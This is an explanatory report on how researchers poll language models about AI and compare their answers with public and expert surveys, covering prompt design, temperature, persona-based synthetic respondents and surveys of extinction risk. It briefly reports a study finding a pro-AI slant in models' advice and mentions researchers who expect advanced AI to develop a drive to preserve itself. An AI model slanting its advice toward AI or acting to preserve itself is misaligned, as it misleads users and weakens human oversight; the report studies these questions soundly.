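# Measuring language models' attitudes toward AI against public and expert surveys

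## What is being measured when a language model takes a poll about AI?

A large language model is a program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Since 2022, researchers have asked these models opinion-poll questions and compared their answers with people's. Some questions are about artificial intelligence (AI) itself, such as whether it will eliminate jobs or whether its growing use is welcome. In the basic procedure, researchers copy a question and its answer options from a published survey, send them to the model, and compare its reply with the published percentages. It is less clear what the reply measures, because a model produces answers differently from a person and the comparison sets one model against thousands of respondents.

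### Why researchers poll models about AI

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that in February 2026, 24% of US adults used a chatbot daily and another 25% used one less often. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million publicly released conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them, mostly requests for information, drafts or help with documents. Those conversations are not a random sample of chatbot use, but they suggest that if a model leans towards or against AI, people encounter that lean mainly in its explanations and advice, since very few people give chatbots questionnaires.

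There is some evidence that language models favor AI when they give advice. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) had eleven models estimate salaries and changed only the job title, from an ordinary one to a matched AI-related one. The estimates rose by about 10%.

The companies that train the models also have a stake in the answers, because they sell AI. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that industry has reason to follow public opinion on AI, if only out of concern about a backlash. A company might therefore prefer a model that speaks well of AI, though a motive is weak evidence that anyone acted on it. The answers could also come to favor AI without anyone intending it. Trabelsi and colleagues list several possible causes, none of which they tested: training text that ties AI to growth and innovation,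 instructions that tell the model it is an AI assistant, and training that rewards answers people find ambitious or agreeable.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

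The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast amount of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result, a base model, continues a text much as its training text would. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) describes this step for the original ChatGPT. People wrote example answers for the model to imitate and ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI turned the rankings into an automatic score and trained the model to score well. Other developers replace part of the human ranking with AI feedback, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Anthropic used this method, called Constitutional AI, on the model polled in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global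 Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). An answer about AI can pick up a slant at any of these stages, and readers cannot tell which from the answer alone.

Suppose a poll question has three options, and the model gives 5% to A, 25% to B and 70% to C. If the program draws at random from these probabilities, the same question will get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature $T$ the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so at $T = 0.5$ option C rises to about 88% and A falls below 1%. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, here C, so the answers don't show that B had a probability of 25%. To get the whole response distribution (the share of answers on each option), researchers either read the probabilities directly or ask the question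 many times.

In a model's answer distribution, 25% for an option means that a single model would choose it on a quarter of its runs, whereas in a poll it means that a quarter of the people chose it.

### How a poll arrives at a percentage

One survey item, a question with fixed answer options, can serve as an example throughout. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans how the growing use of AI in everyday life makes them feel. The answer options are "more excited than concerned", the reverse, "more concerned than excited", and a middle option, "equally concerned and excited". In June 2026, 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 1% gave no answer (Pew Research Center, 2026). The options form a rating scale, a set of answers ordered from excitement to concern, although the middle option appears last on the screen. Pew varies the order of the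 other two between respondents because people too can favour an option for its place in the list.

These figures are meant to represent all adults in the United States who do not live in an institution. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how Pew draws a random sample of them. Pew writes to random addresses from a Postal Service file that covers 90% to 98% of the population, and invites whichever adult in each household has the next birthday to join a standing panel. For the June poll, it selected 4,069 panel members, and 3,488 answered, a response rate of 86%. The rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it.

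Pollsters use weighting to correct for groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Each person in such a group counts for more, until the sample matches the country on age, education, party affiliation, the 2024 vote and other traits. The margin of error here is 1.8 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 1.7 points, and unequal weights widen it slightly. The margin covers only sampling error, and Pew warns that question wording can add error of its own.

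Pew has changed the wording of its recurring question once. In 2021, the question opened with a definition of AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do. Pew dropped the definition for 2022, and the "more concerned" share went from 37% to 38%. The share rose to 52% in 2023 with the question unchanged, so the wording probably explains little of the rise.

Pew writes such items for people who may have given AI little thought. Yam told 80,000 Hours that the questions cover only broad attitudes, avoid technical terms and often include a "not sure" option. The excitement item has no such option, but a companion item about AI and jobs does, and 14% of Americans chose it in June 2026. Pollsters have experience interpreting "not sure" from people who have hardly considered a subject, but it is much less clear how to interpret it from a model whose training text probably contains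 more about AI than anyone could read.

### Stance, knowledge and format

Suppose a model answers the running item with "equally concerned and excited". This answer could be a stance, a position on AI that the model expresses whenever the subject comes up. It could reflect knowledge of what people think, since Pew's results and news stories about them are likely to be in the training text. Or it could come from the format, meaning the list of options and the instruction to pick one.

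Researchers try to separate a model's stance from its knowledge of public opinion by using two kinds of prompt. In an own-view prompt, they ask for the model's own view. In a forecast prompt, they ask what share of a population would give each answer. A reply of "9, 52 and 37%" to a forecast prompt shows knowledge of the poll, but not which answer the model would pick for itself.

Durmus and colleagues showed that a model's default answer can differ widely from its belief about how a group would answer. Asked directly about sex between unmarried adults, their model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. Asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave 73.9%. Among actual Russian respondents, about 31% chose that answer and 42.1% chose "morally acceptable". The model's belief about Russians was therefore wrong, which the researchers read as a possible sign of stereotyping.

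A question's format can produce an answer even when the model has no view. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report in *QSTN* that one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last. Pew's item always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. A model with this bias would appear ambivalent about AI, but it would appear just as ambivalent about any other topic if the options were in that order.

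Whether a model is told to choose also matters. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models 62 political propositions with four options each and did not insist on a choice. Four of the models never picked an option, and even the most compliant did so only about three quarters of the time. Most of the replies that didn't pick an option included a statement that an AI has no personal opinions. These models are now old, but the problem is general. When a researcher has to force a choice, the answer shows which option the model picks under instruction, though without that instruction it may usually pick none.

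### What "attitude" means for a model

The running item asks how something makes the respondent *feel*, which is hard to interpret when the respondent is a program. Researchers can avoid the problem by defining an attitude as a stable pattern of expressed answers. On that definition, "the model has a negative attitude towards AI" means that it keeps giving answers that would count as negative if a person gave them. This leaves open whether the model believes or feels anything. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, use "LM opinions" with similar caution. They do not regard language models as having opinions of their own, and treat the answers as reflecting the opinions of the people who shaped the model.

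In *Greener Than Humans?*, for example, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions from a German national survey of environmental attitudes to 31 models. The survey divides an attitude into cognition (how people assess environmental problems), affect (their emotional response) and behaviour. The researchers could use the affect items unchanged, but they were scoring agreement with sentences about being worried. Because a model does not heat a home or drive to work, they rewrote the behaviour items to ask what it would recommend to others.

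Stability is the most important part of this definition. An attitude should stay the same when the question is repeated, harmlessly reworded or given with its options in a different order, and it should also appear in answers to related questions. Kunkel and colleagues excluded three models because their answers depended on the order of the options. By this definition, those models had no measurable attitude on the subject.

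One can object that this leaves too much out of the concept. Pollsters care about people's answers partly because the answers help predict other things, such as how people will vote or what they will buy. With a model, researchers have to show separately that its answers predict anything else it does. Durmus and colleagues concede that these surveys were not designed for language models, which limits their construct validity (whether they measure what they are supposed to). Röttger and colleagues found that models took different positions again when they could answer in free text, and recommend claims about a model in a particular use over general claims about its values. A "more concerned" answer to Pew's item therefore does not establish that the same model will advise a student against a career in machine learning.

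### From political quizzes to national polls

Researchers gave survey questions to language models before ChatGPT existed. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) turned items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, into prompts and compared the results across 13 cultures. The method became widely known through cruder tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a week, the researcher David Rozado had given it several online political orientation quizzes and published the results (UnHerd, 2022).

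According to The Decoder, Rozado credited OpenAI later that December with an apparent move towards neutrality, but withdrew the credit in January, when 14 of 15 tests came out left-leaning. Rozado's fuller account, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), had to combine versions of the chatbot because the January version refused some questions in one quiz that the December version had answered.

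A quiz of this kind places respondents on a map whose centre the quiz's author chose, and provides no public answers to compare with theirs. Hartmann and colleagues came closer to a public comparison in January 2023, when they gave ChatGPT 630 political statements, many from the voting advice websites that Germans and Dutch people use before elections, and compared the outcome with real election results. ChatGPT agreed most with the Greens in both countries. Two larger studies that year drew on opinion polls. Santurkar and colleagues used Pew's American surveys, and Durmus and colleagues took 2,556 questions from international ones. Polls provide a reference population, the group of people whose answers are compared with a model's. This makes it possible to measure a gap, which is any difference between the two sets of answers.

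The size of the gap between a model and the public depends partly on how it is calculated. To compare ChatGPT with German voters, Hartmann and colleagues converted its agreement with six parties into something like vote shares. The largest gap was for the Socialists, whose share was 13.7 percentage points higher for ChatGPT than among voters. But the conversion spreads support quite evenly, so small parties get larger shares than they do in real elections. A respondent who agreed equally with all six parties would have shown a gap of about 11 points in the Socialists' favour.

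Whether models appear to lean one way also depends on whether they are compared with the average respondent or with the spread of responses. In the German environmental study, 19 of the 31 models scored above the average respondent on both cognition and affect, which looks like a clear green lean. But 22 fell within one standard deviation of the survey results, a range that includes roughly two thirds of the German public, so most of the models gave answers that would be unremarkable from an individual German.

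A model that answered "equally concerned and excited" to Pew's item on every run would be just as hard to interpret. It would choose that option 63 percentage points more often than the American public did in June 2026, and 55 points more often than in November 2021, when 45% of people chose it. The gap could come from training in even-handedness, from text written when the public was less worried, or from a tendency to pick the last option on the list.

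## What do the public and AI experts say about AI, and how were they asked?

Americans are on balance more worried than hopeful about AI. Three surveys of both the public and people who work on AI found the experts more hopeful, by about 16 to 39 percentage points. Much of that range probably comes from differences in whom the pollsters reached and how they worded their questions. Anyone who compares a model with "the public" or "the experts" is therefore comparing it with the people who answered one of these surveys.

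### What Americans expect from AI

Besides regularly asking how AI makes people feel now, Pew Research Center has asked them to predict its effects. In February 2026, it asked 5,119 adults what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Some 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected both equally and 13% were not sure. The respondents came from the same standing panel as those in the June poll, and Pew puts the margin of error at 1.6 points.

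The same people were less pessimistic about AI's impact on them personally, which 31% expected to be negative and 23% positive. Asking about the respondent instead of society therefore reduced the lead of negative over positive answers from 24 points to 8.

Other answers from February were more lopsided, with 63% saying AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. About seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. Familiarity with AI does not seem to make people approve of it, since adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, yet 48% of them expected it to have a negative impact on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

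Opinion also varies widely by subject. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152*, from August 2024, 44% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years, but only 9% expected one on elections. A researcher who asks mostly about medical care will therefore find a fairly hopeful public, instead of the very pessimistic one they would find by asking about elections or news.

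### How public opinion has changed

Pew Research Center has asked its question on excitement and concern about AI six times. The results below are from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Date of poll | More excited (%) | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 18 | 37 | 45 |
| December 2022 | 15 | 38 | 46 |
| July–August 2023 | 10 | 52 | 36 |
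| August 2024 | 11 | 51 | 38 |
| June 2025 | 10 | 50 | 38 |
| June 2026 | 9 | 52 | 37 |

Nearly all of the change over these five years came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's release. The "more concerned" share rose by 14 points, while the "equally both" share fell by 10 and the "more excited" share by 5. Since then, the "more concerned" share has stayed between 50% and 52%, a range that sampling error alone could produce.

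Worry may still have deepened since 2023 without showing up in this question, because someone who was already "more concerned than excited" has no stronger answer to give. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years did rise, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Pew Research Center's article on the June results, also reports that concern among young adults has kept climbing.

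Some apparent changes in opinion may come from changes in question wording. In 2024, Pew asked about AI's impact on "the U.S.", and about 34% of the public expected it to be negative. In 2026, Pew asked about "society" instead, and the figure was 40%. Opinion may have soured in the 18 months between the polls, or "society" may bring different things to mind from "the U.S.". The two polls don't provide enough information to separate these explanations, so the six-point difference should not be treated as a trend.

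### How experts differ from the public

The best-known comparison of the two groups is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions in 2024. To find the experts, they listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. They then looked up their email addresses and asked them to confirm that they lived in the United States and worked on AI.

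| Answer | Public (%) | Experts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 17 | 56 |
| More excited than concerned | 11 | 47 |
| More concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38 | 38 |
| More likely to benefit than harm me | 24 | 76 |
| Will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64 | 39 |
| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
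| Would like more control over AI in my life | 55 | 57 |

The middle answer to the running item, "equally concerned and excited", was equally common among experts and the public, so that answer alone doesn't show whether a model is closer to one group or the other.

The public's greater uncertainty explains little of why it is less hopeful than the experts. On personal benefit and harm, 33% of the public chose "not sure", compared with 9% of the experts. Among those who did choose a side, about 36% of the public and 84% of the experts expected to benefit, still a difference of 48 points.

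Experts were not more optimistic than the public about everything. They were almost as doubtful about AI's effect on elections. 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, perhaps because the experts knew more about self-driving vehicles.

The expert percentages are less reliable than the public ones. McClain and colleagues weighted the public sample but not the expert one, because no definitive figures exist on who the country's AI experts are. This matters because 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the US, compared with 36% of the female experts. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three quarters of the expert respondents were men. If men and women had been equally represented and answered the same way, it would have been about 50%. The experts' reported margin of error, 3.1 points, does not account for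 uncertainty about the sample's makeup or the chance that enthusiasts were more willing to reply.

Two later surveys suggest how much such choices matter. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) about AI. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of its experts expected a positive impact on the US over 20 years, almost the same as in Pew's survey. But so did 42.0% of its public respondents, about two and a half times Pew's figure. The public probably did not become that much more hopeful after 2024, since Pew's own polls show no such rise. The panel also asks its public respondents for detailed forecasts about AI, which may attract people unusually interested in the subject. The answer options could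 matter too, since about half of the public in Pew's 2024 poll chose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure".

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found both AI experts and the public less hopeful than Pew had. Of their 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals working on AI), 33% viewed AI's long-term impact on society favourably and about half viewed it negatively. Of their 212 members of the public, 10% viewed it favourably and 77% negatively.

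These figures are weak evidence of what practitioners or the public at large think. Loakman and Lin recruited volunteers in 2025 through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site. Most lived in Europe, more than half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of those counted as the public worked in technology. The question was also different. It asked how respondents expected AI's impact to change over a period such as ten years, so someone who thinks AI is harmful now but will become less so could reasonably give a favourable answer. Loakman and Lin object that Pew surveyed only Americans and used a standing panel. The first objection is fair, but Pew recruits its panel from random addresses, which is a better basis for estimating percentages than recruiting volunteers.

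Experts were more hopeful than the public in each survey, but the size of the gap varied. It was 39 points in Pew's survey, 23 in Loakman and Lin's, and about 16 on the forecasting panel.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

Pew's questions cover jobs, daily life and the next 20 years. The usual baseline for questions about whether AI could wipe out humanity is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the October 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. As far as they know, it is the largest survey of AI researchers to date.

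A common worry about such surveys is that people alarmed about AI are more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but response rates can't directly show what the people who didn't reply think.

In the survey, 1,321 of the participants estimated the probability that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities. Both figures are correct, but readers could get very different impressions depending on which one is reported.

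Two other groups answered variants of the question. One group, of 661 people, estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI. The other, of 655, estimated the risk from AI advances in general, as in the original question. The share of people who put the risk at 10% or more was 47% for the original question, 51% for the loss-of-control variant and 41% for the general variant. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the 51% should be no higher than the 47%. With samples of this size, the four-point difference could be chance, or naming a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine.

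Almost all participants also answered a broader question. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%.

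One would expect a higher mean than 16.2%, because this question assumes that very powerful AI has been built, and extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome. The question's format may explain why the mean is not higher. People who are unsure of a probability tend to give answers closer to an even split, which is 50% for a single event but only 20% for each of five outcomes.

On this broader question, researchers became slightly less worried just before or while the public became more worried. The mean probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in the summer of 2022 to 9% in October 2023, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the other four had similar opinions, so the wider sample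 probably doesn't explain the fall.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and its *FAQ* on the survey's method describes the results as coming soon. The 2023 answers are still used as a baseline. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares them with the answers of 241 language models to the same question. However, answers from October 2023 are now more than three years old, and AI has changed a lot since then, so researchers might well give different probabilities today.

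### How far experts disagree

Expert averages hide a lot of disagreement, and many researchers have mixed expectations themselves. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many researchers are therefore hopeful about AI overall but still take the risk of extinction seriously. Asking only whether AI's impact will be positive would miss this.

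Experts from different fields also give different estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Karger and colleagues in which the median estimate was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among experts in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn a badly behaved AI off. People in the second expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and worried more about catastrophe. The AI safety researchers were much less likely than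 the academics or industry professionals to think that catastrophic risks are overstated.

Field's survey had a response rate of 10%, so its percentages are unreliable. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a fellowship on AI risk. The clusters are more informative than the percentages because they suggest that an average can fall between two groups without describing either.

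AI experts don't divide neatly into camps. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But if the survey had included only one of the statements, the experts would have seemed either worried or fairly sceptical, depending on which one it was.

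### How wording changes people's answers

Most of the comparisons above mix differences in wording with differences in who answered. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by testing several wordings on randomly assigned groups of AI researchers. They asked some participants when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when the same would be true of every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

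An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a difference of 69 years is hard to defend as a considered view about the future. But the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. People asked about occupations first considered specific workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, and only people asked about tasks were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest another possible reason, which is that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.

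A smaller change in format affected the forecasts too. Half of the researchers named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of happening, such as 50%. The others estimated the probability that it would happen by a given year. For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 with the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate and average the two.

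These were experts answering questions about their own field, so the effects are hard to attribute to ignorance. A model whose answers change with the wording may therefore be responding as people do.

Survey designers also choose whether to make people weigh hope against worry. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) asked about the two separately. In December 2025, 77% of its 2,002 British respondents agreed with the statement "I feel enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots", and 70% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks. At least 47% must have agreed with both.

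Pew's item would have made these people say which feeling was stronger or that the two were equal. Someone who is very enthusiastic but slightly more worried counts as "more concerned than excited", and so does someone who sees nothing good in AI. The 52% in Pew's latest poll is therefore not the share of Americans who dislike AI.

Survey results also depend on the threshold for a bad outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds of questions in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. "Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. This result is compatible with a median of 5% for extinction, because an event can cost $100 billion without threatening humanity's survival.

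### What people picture when they read "AI"

People who answer the same question about AI may have different things in mind. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 7% mentioned images and videos. A few gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a technology.

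The running item no longer defines AI, so respondents have to supply their own definition. Someone who pictures a homework helper and someone who pictures a killer robot may give opposite answers, even if they have the same opinion of both.

What people picture when asked about AI has probably also changed over time. The share of Americans who said they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Enock and Margetts note that some older surveys measured views of technologies like face recognition and targeted advertising, and those views reveal little about how people regard chatbots. Part of the jump in concern after December 2022 may therefore be a reaction to a new technology rather than a change of mind about the old ones.

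Enock and Margetts avoided some of this ambiguity by asking about "AI chatbots" and giving a description with examples, but their results therefore cannot be compared directly with Pew's. The British figures look much more positive than the American ones, although the subject is narrower and respondents did not have to choose between hope and worry.

### How attitudes differ between countries

The British survey also has a sampling problem. Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, and matched them to the UK population on age, gender and region. But 93% of their respondents had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. If users like chatbots more than non-users do, the survey's figure of 77% feeling enthusiastic is too high for Britain as a whole. Enock and Margetts also cite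 an earlier British survey, the Ada-Turing study, in which 63% considered language models beneficial and 47% were concerned about their use. In both surveys more people were favourable than worried, so that pattern, at least, does not depend on recruiting through Prolific.

Comparisons between countries are fairer when people in each are asked the same question. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. A model could therefore look more favourable to AI than "the public" simply because the survey respondents were American.

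Researchers' forecasts also differ by region. In the 2023 expert survey, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. A survey of American experts, such as Pew's, would miss most of that difference.

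## How is a poll put to a model, and how are its answers compared with people's?

After choosing a survey question and a poll to compare with, a researcher has to decide whose view to ask the model for, how to turn its replies into percentages, and how to measure their distance from people's answers. These choices can reverse a result. In the worked example below, switching from one common distance measure to another changes which of two invented models is closer to the American public.

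### Whose view the prompt asks for

Researchers can ask a model for its own view or for a forecast of the public's answers. They also often use a persona prompt, in which they describe a person, such as a 45-year-old Republican nurse from Ohio, and ask the model to answer as that person would. To estimate a population's opinion, they repeat the question with hundreds or thousands of such descriptions and add up the answers.

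Asking the same model for both its own view and a forecast of the public's answers helps to explain a gap between the two groups of answers, the model's and the public's. Suppose a model answers "more excited than concerned" on most runs, while only 9% of Americans do. Its training text may have led it to overestimate how many people are more excited. If the model forecasts about 10% excited, 37% both and 53% concerned, its forecast is accurate, so an overestimate can't explain the gap. The researcher then has to look for another cause, such as the training that turned the model into an assistant. If the model forecasts 60% excited, an overestimate remains a possible explanation.

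An answer that differs from the public's in this way is not in itself a mistake, because the own-view prompt didn't ask what the public thinks. A person can know that most Americans are worried about AI and still be excited about it.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) scored how closely models' answers matched those of people in various countries, with 1 as a perfect match. Their questions came from the World Values Survey and were not about AI. With no country in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.835 for China. When the researchers told it to pretend to be from China, it scored 0.895. For Germany, the score rose from 0.883 to 0.913. GPT-5 could therefore match both countries more closely than it did by default, so at least part of the original gap was not due to ignorance. The score of the much older GPT-3.5 for China barely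 changed, from 0.782 to 0.785, which could mean that the model knew little about Chinese opinion or was bad at following the instruction.

A model may also forecast a poll accurately only because the results were in its training data. Pew has published results for its excitement item six times, and a model could repeat them without being able to predict the answers to a new question about AI. It is therefore safer to test forecasts on items that pollsters published after the model's training ended, or at least on items they rarely ask.

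### How well models imitate survey respondents

Some companies now use persona prompts to replace human respondents altogether. Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sampling" for this in 2023, according to the methods notes *synthetic respondents*. In one version, the researcher gives the model only demographic profiles and tries to reproduce a group's opinions. In the other, the researcher builds a "digital twin" of one real person, often from that person's earlier survey answers, and uses it to predict their answers to new questions.

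Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate its feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a large American election survey, but the personas' ratings varied less than real people's, which a comparison of averages alone would have missed.

In Pew Research Center's report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published on 30 September 2026, Smith and colleagues tested whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. They concluded that synthetic surveys are a poor guide to public opinion as a whole and even less reliable for certain groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they add that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic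 groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

Both of those errors could arise if a model gives every persona the most common answer for its group. Suppose 60% of women and 45% of men are more concerned than excited about AI. The model would make every female persona concerned and no male persona concerned, turning a 15-point difference into a 100-point one. If 60% of both sexes were concerned, every persona would be. A weaker tendency to favour the most common answer would distort the poll in the same direction.

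Ratto's *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (December 2026) compared persona answers from three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, including technology use. Depending on the topic, the models exaggerated or compressed the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most.

Ratto also found that the answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. Suppose 48% of men and 56% of women hold a view. Using the average of 52% for both groups is off by 4 points for each. A model given demographic details in the prompt might estimate 40% for men and 66% for women. It would correctly show that more women than men hold the view, but its estimates would be off by 8 and 10 points.

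Some of the most detailed figures on the size of the errors come from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* says that in the company's first test, synthetic samples came within 4 points of the true percentages on frequently asked political questions, but the error within subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest ones. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a system called THESEUS came within about 2 points of real polls on approval of President Trump and on voting intention for Congress, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

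That pattern would be expected if the models were partly repeating published polls. Models can't predict elections from memory alone, because nobody knows the result in advance. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data did somewhat worse than same-day polling averages, missing the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, compared with 6.4 for the averages. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.)

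On questions about AI, a model's own bias can also affect the answers its personas give. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared digital twins with the people they imitate. According to Scimex's summary, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the twins' answers correlated only modestly with those of their humans, and the twins were more optimistic than people about technology. If they are also more optimistic about AI, a synthetic poll would understate public concern, and the researcher could not detect this without polling real people.

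Pew Research Center does not use AI in place of respondents, except in experiments. Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, accepts that models may get better at imitating people, but argues that the point of polling is to ask real people what they think. In a study of models' attitudes, persona answers show only what a model associates with a kind of person, which is different from both the model's default answers and what such people think.

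### How researchers turn replies into percentages

Once the prompt is settled, there are four common ways to get a response distribution out of a model.

A researcher can get a model's whole distribution of answers from a single query by labeling Pew's options A, B and C and looking up the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next token. This requires access to the probabilities, which many companies restrict. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, note that OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so an option could end up with no probability.

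A more serious problem is that the reply may not begin with a letter. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 2%, B 10% and C 8%, and the remaining 80% goes to the word "I", as the start of "I don't have feelings about this, but...". Researchers usually rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 100%, which gives 10%, 50% and 40%. The rescaled figures look like complete poll results even though they leave out the 80% of replies that would begin with "I", which might have ended in a different option or in none.

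Ahnert and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who showed that a model's first token can disagree with its full reply. One remedy is to start the answer for the model, with words such as "My answer is", and then read the probabilities for the next token. In Ahnert and colleagues' tests, this helped only a little, and it made the predictions slightly worse on one of the four surveys.

The second way is to ask the model the same question many times and let it answer normally. This works with any model, including those that reason at length before answering, but it costs more and adds sampling error. If a model would choose an option on 25% of its runs, 100 runs will estimate that share to within about 8.5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, and 1,000 runs to within about 2.7.

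Researchers can also ask the model to write the distribution itself, for example "excited 10%, both 40%, concerned 50%". Liu and colleagues used this method because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) had found it more accurate than reading the probabilities or having the model write a series of individual answers.

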